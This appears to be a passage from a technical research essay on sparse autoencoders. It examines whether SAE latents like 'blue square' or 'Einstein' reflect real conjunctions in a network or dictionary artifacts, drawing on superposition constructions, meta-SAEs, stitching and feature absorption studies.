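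The scores could still hide some composites. They are averages over many pairs, so a handful of composite latents would hardly change them. A high score also doesn't prove that an SAE separates the features, because an SAE with a single latent that always fires would score 1 on both measures. And no later layer reads these activations, so the study tests what SAEs learn but can't test methods for finding readers. (In language models, the same researchers found that latents combine much less neatly.)

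### How one layer can compute every pair

The simplest positive control has one neuron for each pair of inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as in network B. For m inputs this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that a layer can compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons, provided that only a few inputs are active at a time. Their construction has three steps:

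1. For each neuron, pick a random set of inputs. Give these inputs weight 1 and all the others weight 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. It then outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is active, 1 if two are active, and 2 if three are.
3. To read "blue and square", average the outputs of all neurons that have both blue and square among their inputs.

Suppose the layer has 2,000 neurons and each one picks each input with probability 0.1. About 20 neurons will then have both blue and square among their inputs. The readout averages these 20 neurons:

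| Active inputs | Outputs of the 20 neurons | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | all 0 | 0 |
| Blue, large | 1 for the two or so that also take "large", otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Large, striped | 1 for any neuron that takes both, otherwise 0 | 0.01 |
| Blue, square, large | 2 for the two or so that also take "large", otherwise 1 | 1.1 |

The average is close to 1 when blue and square are both present and close to 0 otherwise. These expected values don't depend on m, so the same 2,000 neurons would give the same expected averages with 1,000 inputs. But 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and a few of those are likely to get an unlucky set of neurons. To guarantee the result for every pair, the layer must grow with m, though only slowly.

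No neuron in this layer represents only "blue and square". A typical neuron receives 100 of the 1,000 inputs and so contributes to 4,950 pairs. The lack of a dedicated neuron is therefore no evidence against a real conjunction. If no other inputs are active, u and v are zero, because one input alone activates nothing, and the joint component w is 1 on the 20 neurons and 0 on the rest.

### Why the published widths differ

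The exact width depends on what the network receives and what it must compute. The paper's version for a 2024 workshop at the ICML conference contains several figures, all of which leave out factors that are powers of log m. Here s is the largest number of active inputs and ε is the largest error that a readout may make:

| Task | Width |
|---|---|
| All pairs, each input on its own coordinate (Theorem 1) | 1/ε² |
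| All pairs, inputs in superposition (Theorem 2) | √m/ε² |
| All pairs, inputs in superposition (abstract) | m^(2/3) |
| Deep circuits with m logical operations per layer (Theorem 8) | m^(2/3)·s² |

Theorems 1 and 2 hold for fixed s and ε, large m, and inputs of 0 or 1. They guarantee that suitable weights exist, with a linear readout for each pair that stays within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. For one layer, Theorem 2 gives a smaller width than the abstract does. The abstract's exponent of 2/3 matches the result for deep circuits, where extra layers have to correct errors before they accumulate.

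The missing log factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues give the factor in Theorem 1 as log⁸ m, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. That is 5% of the number of pairs, before accounting for ε or constants. The theorem therefore doesn't give a practical estimate of how many neurons a real network would need.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing m′ pairwise ANDs takes at least about √(m′·log m′) neurons. For all pairs of m inputs, m′ is about m²/2, so the bound is at least of order m, well above √m. This bound and the result of Hänni and colleagues can both be true, because the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs with suitable parameters, while Hänni and colleagues need only one fixed list.

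### A network trained to compute the pairs

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 ReLU neurons, with exactly three inputs active at a time. A linear readout had to output the AND of every pair of inputs. The training loss gave more weight to the rare cases where one or both inputs of a pair were active, since otherwise the network could get a low loss by nearly always outputting 0.

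The network learned a different solution from the one in the theorem. Each neuron's weights had only two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron received every input. Every neuron also contributed to every output. The network learned this dense solution even when the layer had enough neurons for each pair of inputs to have its own.

For any given pair, such as blue and square, the neurons fall into four classes according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, they respond as follows:

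| Class | Weights for blue, square | Neither | Blue only | Square only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row is exactly the AND. The third active input adds noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over many neurons in each class. Newgas uses an approximate argument to estimate that the dense solution is more accurate than the sparse construction when few inputs are active. With 100 inputs, the pattern began to break down at around ten active inputs, and some networks learned to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

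We can use the table to check that this network really is case 4. The joint component is 0 for class A, −0.1 for B₁ and B₂, and 0.05 for C. Applying the readout to it gives 4(0 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1, so the whole response comes from w, and removing w would reduce the output to 0. The same is true of any linear readout r that computes an AND exactly:

r·w = r·h(both) − r·h(blue only) − r·h(square only) + r·h(neither) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

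A linear reader must use w to respond only to the conjunction. Case 2, where a later neuron builds the conjunction from separate parts, requires a nonlinear reader.

Checking the weights matters because training a network on a task doesn't guarantee that it learns the expected mechanism. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute more than 50 nonlinear functions at once, since its loss was lower than computing 50 functions separately could achieve. Later work found that this advantage came from a linear mixing term in the training target and disappeared when the term was removed. Anyone who had used the network as a positive control based on its loss alone would have wrongly assumed that it computed more than 50 functions.

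### Conjunctions that appear without training

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The learned two-value weights gave a lower loss than random weights, but only by a constant factor.

Hänni and colleagues prove a related result for sufficiently wide layers with normally distributed random weights and no biases. A readout for "blue and square" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for blue and square have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only blue is present, the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, while opposite weights partly cancel. For weights with a standard deviation of 1 and no other active inputs, the same-sign group then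 averages about 0.80 and the opposite-sign group about 0.33. The difference, suitably scaled, gives the AND.

The joint component in such a layer isn't small either. For a wide layer with no other inputs active, w works out to be about 60% as long as u or v, and about three quarters of its squared length lies outside the plane that u and v span. So ReLU's nonlinearity alone can produce a large joint component in a new direction. It would make sense to compare w in a trained network with w in an untrained one.

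A conjunction can therefore be readable even though training did not put it there for a purpose. If no later component reads it, it is case 3. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can find the exclusive-or of arbitrary properties in language models. They also warn that a successful probe, a direction that explains much of the variance, or an SAE latent may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept.

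Another control is to randomise the SAE instead of the network. Shi and colleagues report experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's encoder or decoder at random values, or kept its decoder vectors close to their random starting points. On a test of how well descriptions of latents predict when they fire, these SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On one test of causal editing, they scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. But in a different study, which tested edits to a known circuit in GPT-2, a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. A clear description of a "blue square" latent is therefore weak evidence that training found something in the network, and causal tests differ in how well they distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones.

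### Running the same test on both controls

None of the studies described here ran the same test on both kinds of control. Researchers trained SAEs on the networks with separate parts and examined the decoder vectors or the sets of latents that fired. Newgas examined the weights of the AND network and suggested the task as a testbed for interpretability tools, but did not train an SAE.

A combined experiment could use four layers, one for each case, with the same inputs throughout:

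| Layer on which to train the SAE | What reads the layer | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer that stores the inputs in superposition | Outputs that each report one input | 1 |
| The same linear layer | A ReLU layer trained to compute ANDs | 2 |
| Frozen random ReLU layer | Linear outputs that each report one input | 3 |
| ReLU layer trained to compute ANDs | Linear outputs that each report one pair | 4 |

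The formula for linear readouts makes the third row a safe example of case 3. An output that indicates only "blue" gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 when applied to w, so it can't depend on the joint component.

In the data that Newgas used, a given pair occurs on only one input in 1,650, so an SAE would be unlikely to learn a latent for it. The experiment should therefore make some pairs common, at the same frequency in all four settings. It should also train the AND networks to output the ANDs of only half of these pairs. In the fourth layer, the other half would probably still have joint components, as in a random layer, but no output would use them. A test that depended only on how often a pair occurs, or on the size of w, would not distinguish the two halves.

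If the SAEs learned composite latents, each test's score could be the number of these latents it assigned to the right case. Methods that use only activations should fail to separate the first two rows, as with networks A and B. Removing w should lower the outputs for the pairs the network was trained to report and leave the outputs in the third row almost unchanged.

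## Whether the decoder vector is a sum of its parts

Nobody has a table of the right answers for a language model, but the dictionary is easy to inspect. In cases 1 and 2, the decoder vector of the "blue square" latent was (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is the sum of the blue and square directions, rescaled. If the vector also had a joint component in a new direction, those two directions could not fully reproduce it. One can therefore approximate a composite latent's decoder vector with a combination of a few simpler directions and examine the remainder. This test requires no new inputs and can be run on every latent in a dictionary.

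### Fitting one decoder vector

Let d be the decoder vector and a₁, …, a_m the candidate parts, usually called atoms. The task is to choose at most k atoms and their coefficients so that the sum comes as close to d as possible:

d = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + r

The vector r is the remainder, and 1 − ‖r‖²/‖d‖² is the share of squared length that the atoms explain. A simple way to choose atoms is matching pursuit, which picks the atom closest in direction to d, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the step on what is left. (*SynthSAEBench* describes a 2026 benchmark that includes SAEs whose encoders work this way.)

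In cases 3 and 4 a blue square had the activation (1, 1, 1). A latent that reconstructs it has the decoder vector (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and the fit goes as follows:

| Atoms used | Remainder | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0% |
| Blue | (0, 0.58, 0.58) | 33% |
| Blue, square | (0, 0, 0.58) | 67% |

The remainder points along the joint component w, as expected. In cases 1 and 2, the same two atoms explain 100%. So with the right atoms, the fit can distinguish a latent that contains only its parts from one that contains something more. Like any test of a single layer, it can't separate case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the related point that a linear decoder doesn't show whether the effects of several latents add up in later layers.

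Whether 67% is a large share depends on the number of dimensions and how the atoms are chosen. In three dimensions it is what chance would give, since two of the three coordinates hold two thirds of a random vector's squared length on average. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, two atoms fixed in advance would explain only 0.3% of a random vector's squared length. Choosing the best two from 2,304 random atoms raises the figure to about 3%, and choosing the best four raises it to about 5%. Every reported share needs a baseline that uses the same number of atoms, chosen from a dictionary of the same size.

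Even that baseline can be too low, because decoder vectors don't spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If they varied in only 100 of them, four atoms out of 2,304 would explain roughly a third of a random vector from the same 100 dimensions. A better baseline uses random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder vectors.

### Why only a sparse fit counts

The test is worthless if the fit can use enough atoms. Any 768 linearly independent atoms span the whole space, so they fit every vector exactly, including w and random vectors. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions allows infinitely many exact fits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that, in general, choosing among such fits requires an additional principle. The usual one is sparsity. If two atoms rebuild a "blue square" vector, it is probably made of those two, but a fit with 300 atoms would be almost no evidence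 about any of them.

The choice of atoms matters as much as their number. Other latents in the same dictionary can be poor atoms, because those closest to a composite often represent related things rather than its parts. In a GPT-2 dictionary that has a latent for Einstein, one of the closest other latents responds to Edison, who has much in common with Einstein but isn't a part of him. One could instead take the atoms from a smaller dictionary, whose latents tend to be more general, or learn them from the decoder vectors themselves.

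### Meta-SAEs

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, by Bart, Michael and Patrick, introduced the method in 2024, and Leask and colleagues developed it further. The meta-SAE never receives any text. Each latent of the original SAE contributes its decoder vector as one training example, and the meta-SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few "meta-latents" in a small dictionary.

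The main experiment used an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on the activations entering the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and kept only the largest activations in each batch, which left about four active meta-latents per decoder vector, all with positive coefficients. After 2,000 passes through the data, it explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder vectors, far above the 5% for random vectors in 768 dimensions. Part of this gap arises because learned atoms adapt to the vectors they fit, and because decoder vectors are less spread out than random ones. The original post included a meta-SAE with random decoder directions, which tests whether the choice of atoms matters. Training a meta-SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder vectors would also be useful.

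Leask and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check whether the decompositions made sense. It first explained each latent from inputs that activate it, and then each meta-latent from the latents that activate it. Given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, it had to pick that latent's own explanation out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

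This shows that meta-latents carry information about what a latent responds to. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so a vague hint about the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. The test is also somewhat circular, because the explanation of a meta-latent draws on all the latents that activate it, including the one being tested. A harder version would leave that latent out of the explanation and take the wrong options from its closest neighbours.

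Many of the published decompositions look sensible. A latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. One for rugby splits into sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues and activities in general. Bart and colleagues call their examples slightly cherry-picked and mention that the most frequent meta-latent, active on 2% of latents, has no clear meaning.

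They also tried editing GPT-2's knowledge of cities. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed the country, language, continent and currency that the model associated with Tokyo. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one of Paris's changed only the language and the currency. But the successful edits form a chain: currency alone, then currency and language, then those two and the country, then all four. Moving gradually along a single line from Tokyo to Paris would produce such a chain too. The partial edit seems a bit more selective than that, since it moved the currency slightly further than the full swap did and the country only a third as far. However, the experiment used three cities and searched over all combinations of meta-latents, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

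### What is left of Einstein

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Leask and colleagues summarise its decomposition as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The original post gives all six meta-latents with their strengths:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
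| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Leask and colleagues conclude from examples like this that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. That clearly follows in one sense, since the decoder vector shares directions with many other latents. It is less clear that the Einstein latent is only shorthand for its parts, which is the sense that matters for conjunctions.

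"Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" fit Max Planck just as well. The capital E rules out Planck, but Johann Encke, a German astronomer, still matches at least four of the six. The Einstein latent fires on Einstein and not on everyone who fits the list, so whatever distinguishes him has to be in the exact strengths or in the part of the decoder vector that the six directions don't account for. That part is large. If the six directions were perpendicular and the decoder vector had length 1, these strengths would account for about 37% of its squared length, or about 55% if each pair of directions instead had a cosine of 0.1. Bart and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents".

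The remainder could be at least three things:

- **A joint component.** GPT-2 may add a direction when the other properties come together in this one person.
- **A missing part.** The activation on the word "Einstein" almost certainly records which word it is, and a direction for that word needn't be a conjunction of anything. The meta-SAE also has meta-latents for electricity but apparently none for relativity, which is a rarer topic.
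- **Noise.** SAE training doesn't recover any direction perfectly, and the meta-SAE adds errors of its own.

The size of the remainder doesn't show whether it is noise, a missing part, or a real conjunction. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents has too few to use one on something that only one latent has, so anything unique to Einstein will end up in the remainder. Some follow-up tests are easy. Noise should change when one retrains the SAE from a different starting point, and a missing part might show up as an atom in a larger dictionary. To find out whether the remainder affects the model, one has to remove it from the activation and measure what changes.

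Einstein also differs from a blue square in a way that the decoder vector hides. Anything blue and square is a blue square, but being German, famous and a scientist is not sufficient for being Einstein. A text about Einstein, however, is nearly always about a famous German scientist. Bart and colleagues explain the decomposition by sparsity. Because Einstein has these properties, the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to add them to the reconstruction, so that the separate latents can stay inactive. If this is correct, we should expect "scientist" in the decoder vector even if GPT-2 has a good feature for Einstein. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, concedes that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

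A second check is to look at which inputs make the latent fire. If a latent is only shorthand for its parts, it should fire on nearly all inputs that contain those parts. If it does not fire on many of them, it depends on something else, though this could be another ordinary part missing from the list.

### Atomic relative to what?

Meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the fit became only slightly worse. They take this to mean that large dictionaries consist partly of compositions of the latents in small ones. This is good evidence about how the dictionaries relate to each other, but it gives no reason to think the small dictionary is a more accurate list of the network's own features, because a small dictionary has so few latents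 that it has to represent rare things with latents for common ones.

One reader of the original post raised the sharper objection that even an ideal SAE, with exactly one latent per true feature, might be compressible by a smaller meta-SAE that drops rare properties while losing little. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, although he wasn't sure that such a dictionary is possible or even desirable. I think the reader has the stronger argument, for a reason that Olah's coloured shapes already suggest.

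Suppose a network computes a feature for each coloured shape, and later layers also use the colour on its own. The features for blue squares and blue circles could then share a "blue" direction. A meta-SAE would find that direction and decompose both features, although the network uses each of them.

The share explained also depends on how the dictionary was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ordinary SAEs with a nested design, in which the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. At 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance of the ordinary decoder vectors and 42% of the nested ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that the nested latents are better separated. Martin-Linares and Ling likewise treat a large explained share as evidence of redundant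 and composite latents. Both readings are reasonable as claims about dictionaries, but the share explained can't by itself measure how the network represents anything, because it depends on how the dictionary was trained.

SAE latents do count as atoms by another criterion. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) requires atoms to be nearly perpendicular under a specially defined inner product, and finds that SAE vectors from two Gemma models and a Llama model come close to this. The two results are compatible. A latent that is an equal sum of four perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them and zero with thousands of others. Almost all pairs in the dictionary then look perpendicular, even though the latent is made entirely of four atoms.

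### Training against decomposable latents

If composites are a problem, one could try to prevent them during training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise pairs of decoder vectors that point in similar directions. Levinson instead penalises decoder vectors that a meta-SAE can rebuild. For a latent i with decoder vector dᵢ and meta-SAE reconstruction d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

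pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The penalty equals 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs a decoder vector perfectly and falls towards 0 as the reconstruction error grows. The SAE's loss includes the average penalty, multiplied by a weight λ. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE, which adapts to the new decoder vectors.

Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, together with a meta-SAE of 1,800 meta-latents, and compared it with an SAE trained without the penalty. The main measure was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two latents' on-off patterns. At the best setting, the mean absolute phi fell by 7.5%, while the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Putting the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2 raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A score for how well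 a latent's activity can be predicted from a written explanation improved by 7.6% on average, although only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher.

The fall in phi may be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had a mean absolute phi of 0.00227, but Levinson reports about 0.00215 for four other SAEs trained without the penalty. If the measurements are comparable, the improvement over those four is only about 2%. Strengthening the penalty to λ = 1 raised phi by 2.6% to 3.8%, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions that share genuine structure.

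Low phi is also a doubtful sign that a dictionary has separated the parts. Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, all equally common and independent. In a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, two colours never occur together, so their phi is −0.5. The same is true of two shapes, while a colour and a shape have a phi of 0. The mean absolute phi across all pairs is 0.2. In a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, every pair has a phi of −0.125. The composite dictionary therefore scores better on this measure, even if the network stores only the parts.

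Levinson's case studies involve a different problem from the blue squares. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a latent for each sense. The penalised SAE also split "let" into three uses. The original latents fired on any of several senses, whereas a composite latent fires only when two properties occur together. The new latents are, if anything, closer to composites, since each combines a word with a particular sense. Splitting the original latents may well be useful, but it isn't evidence that the penalty breaks conjunctions into their parts.

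The penalty can improve the dictionary, but it doesn't always. Under the penalty, an SAE can replace "blue square" with separate latents for blue and square, which would be correct in cases 1 and 2. In case 4 it could learn a latent for w alone and let the separate latents handle the rest, which would also be an improvement. But it can also keep the composite and tilt its decoder vector out of the plane of blue and square. If 2% of the vector's squared length ends up outside the plane, the reconstruction of a blue square loses 2% of its squared length, and the latent looks slightly less decomposable even though the network hasn't changed.

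Which of these happens depends on λ, on how many latents may be active and on the size of the meta-SAE, not on what later layers use. The penalty therefore favors dictionaries that are hard to compress, and separate evidence is needed to show that the network's features are also hard to compress. A large remainder is also weaker evidence of a joint component once training has penalized decomposability.

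### Errors in both directions

A dictionary artifact can look irreducible because its parts are missing. Suppose the atoms include "square" but not "blue". In case 1, the fit then explains only half of the "blue square" vector, and the remainder is simply the blue direction. This is likely to happen in practice, because an SAE that has learned composites may have no latents for the parts. Consider a dictionary with only the four pairs of blue or red and square or circle. If all four vectors have the same length, then in network A

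blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

This fit is exact but needs a negative coefficient. With only positive coefficients, the other three latents explain just half of the vector. A meta-SAE can do better by learning "blue" from the two blue latents, if the dictionary contains enough combinations to make this worthwhile.

A real conjunction can also be mistaken for a plain sum. Suppose blue alone gives (1, 0), square alone gives (0, 1), and a blue square gives (1.5, 1.5), because an earlier layer strengthens both parts when they occur together. A later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2), which is 0 for blue, 0 for square and 1 for a blue square. If we remove the joint component, (0.5, 0.5), the output for a blue square drops to 0. This is case 4, even though the blue and square directions explain 100% of the decoder vector.

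This problem can arise even when the joint component lies only partly in the plane of the parts. In Newgas's trained AND network, the weights show that the conjunction is real. When both inputs of a pair are present, class A neurons rise by 0.2 above their resting level, and the other three classes fall by 0.05. If the two weight values are distributed at random, class A contains 9/16 of the neurons, B₁ and B₂ contain 3/16 each, and C contains 1/16. The two parts would then explain about 84% of the decoder vector of a latent that reconstructs this change. The AND readout gives zero for each part, so its entire response comes from the other 16%.

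## Whether the composite survives a change of dictionary

Each decoder vector in these tests came from a single training run. A different number of latents, sparsity level, random seed or training set would have produced a different dictionary from the same network. If a "blue square" latent appears in an SAE with 4,000 latents but not in one with 2,000 or 8,000, it probably reflects the dictionary more than the network.

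This reasoning can mislead in both directions. A small dictionary may miss a real conjunction because blue squares are rare, and an artifact may appear in every dictionary if blue things in the training data are nearly always square, since training for sparsity then favors combining the two in every SAE. Persistence is therefore most informative when the change of dictionary also changes how strongly training favors that combination.

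Two large studies varied the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries combine the latents of smaller ones, but Peng and colleagues argue that sufficiently large dictionaries separate them.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on activations from the same layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes that doubled from 768 latents to 98,304. They compared pairs of SAEs by moving latents from the larger one into the smaller one, which they call SAE stitching. The procedure has four steps:

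1. For each latent of the larger SAE, find the highest cosine between its decoder vector and any decoder vector of the smaller SAE.
2. If this cosine is below 0.7, call it a novel latent. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
4. Link every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine is above 0.7. For each connected group, remove the smaller SAE's latents and insert the larger SAE's.

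The smaller SAE gradually turns into the larger one. The threshold of 0.7 came from exploratory tests. Adding latents below it mostly reduced the smaller SAE's error, while adding latents above it mostly increased the error by duplicating information. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4.

Novel latents show that small dictionaries miss some features. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE have cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the larger SAE's latents below the cosine threshold to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

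The evidence for composites comes from the fourth step. Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents of the smaller SAE, and the swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect if a larger SAE replaced "blue" and "square" with "blue square". But a latent can also be close to several others because those latents are close to each other, so these links are only suggestive.

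The threshold also limits which composites the method can find. An equal sum of two perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.707 with each, which is just high enough to link it to both. An equal sum of three perpendicular parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if the smaller SAE already has all three. The "blue square" vector with a joint component, (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), also counts as novel if the smaller SAE has only "blue" and "square".

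Using the change in error instead of the cosine doesn't solve this. Suppose a blue square has the activation (1, 1, 1) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (1, 1, 0), for a squared error of 1. Adding the composite latent's (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 1), which raises the error to 2 even though the latent supplied the missing joint component. A better test would readjust the strengths of all the latents after the addition. The error would then fall to 0 here, whereas adding an artifact would leave it no lower than before the addition.

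### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their SAEs keep only the k most active latents on each input. They set k to 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for larger ones with up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

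A latent counts as persistent if a one-to-one matching gives it a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Among the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. For Gemini, Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the SAEs with k = 128 and with a new seed:

| Latents | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 | Shared with a new seed at the same size |
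|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, so if a rare composite does not persist, that is only weak evidence that it is an artifact.

The study also followed some known properties from size to size. One was whether a word starts with "a", which is a broader "parent" of starting with "ab", "ap" and so on. At each size, Peng and colleagues picked the latent that best detected words in "a" and measured how often it fired on words with four of the longer prefixes:

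| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, the general latent has mostly stopped firing on three of the groups, each of which has its own latent. In the last row, the general latent is back, alongside the specific ones. When the smaller SAEs also had k = 128, the general latent no longer disappeared, so the loss seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

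### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with "molecules", which are decoder vectors that mix several atomic directions. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every dog or cat is also a pet. If the SAE has one latent for the whole family, the best choice is a mixture of all three atoms. With two latents, the best choice is "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, the SAE can learn the atoms, but it needs two active latents for a dog instead of one. So a large dictionary isn't enough to recover the atoms if k is too small.

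To look for molecules in real SAEs, they used decoder vectors from the SAE with 131,072 latents as stand-ins for atoms. They chose the best latent for each of 23 prefixes that begin with "a" and used least squares to rebuild vectors from smaller SAEs. The "ab" latent of the 2,048-latent SAE came out as

d(ab) ≈ 0.85·a(ab) + 0.36·a(a)

where a(ab) and a(a) are the stand-in atoms for "ab" and "a". If these are nearly perpendicular, as most prefix directions in the largest SAE are, the "ab" direction accounts for about 72% of the vector's squared length and the "a" direction for about 13%.

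The decomposition explains why the general latent stopped firing on words in "ab". The specific latent already adds some of the "a" direction, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off. But the supposed atom "ab" is itself a composite, even in the largest SAE, because starting with "ab" means having "a" as the first letter and "b" as the second. None of the 23 directions represents "second letter b", so the fit can't show whether "ab" is a real conjunction or just the sum of two letter features.

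### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had already described the same effect in *A is for Absorption* and called it feature absorption. They trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions, and the latent for feature 0 did not fire when feature 1 was present.

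A short identity shows why this works. Let the parent have strength p and direction u, and let the child have strength c and direction v:

p·u + c·v = (p − c)·u + c·(u + v)

If p and c are both 1, the first term on the right is zero, so one latent is enough where two would otherwise be needed. This fails on inputs where the child is stronger than the parent, because p − c is then negative and a latent can't take negative values. The theory of Peng and colleagues allows for such inputs, which is one reason it predicts that parents can return.

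In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with "s" that didn't fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction from a linear probe, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active. Removing its contribution had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed only the part of the contribution that didn't lie along the probe direction, there was no significant effect.

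A composite latent may affect behaviour just because it carries one of its parts. A researcher who found "short" and "starts with S" in one vector, and saw that the vector had a large causal effect, might wrongly conclude that the model uses their conjunction.

### Do larger dictionaries combine or separate?

The two main results are less contradictory than they look. The 72.6% of Gemini latents that persist amount to 2,974 latents, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary. The rest of that dictionary could include many composites. A large SAE could keep separate latents for "blue" and "square" and still add one for "blue square" if the pair is common. The remaining disagreement is whether such composites disappear once the dictionary is large enough.

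Part of the difference comes from how the studies count matches. Suppose a small SAE has latents for three colours and three shapes, and a large one has latents only for the nine colour-shape pairs. "Blue" has a cosine of 0.707 with each of the three blue pairs, and we can match all six small latents to different pairs. All six then count as persistent, although the large SAE has no latent for any colour or shape by itself. Stitching produces the same links, but there they count as evidence of composition.

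Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations. If all nine pairs are equally common, "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of 0.5, so they would not match at a threshold of 0.7. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents still persisted at size 4,096, so the loose cosine threshold can't explain most of the persistence. But a latent that persists under the cosine threshold need not be an atom, since the "ab" molecule has a cosine of about 0.85 with its later counterpart.

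Sparsity is probably a more important difference. The average number of active latents in the GPT-2 SAEs rose only from 35 to 44 as their size grew 128-fold, while Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128. The GPT-2 SAEs were also trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed k, and a penalty on total strength favours composites more, as the earlier comparison of the two constraints showed.

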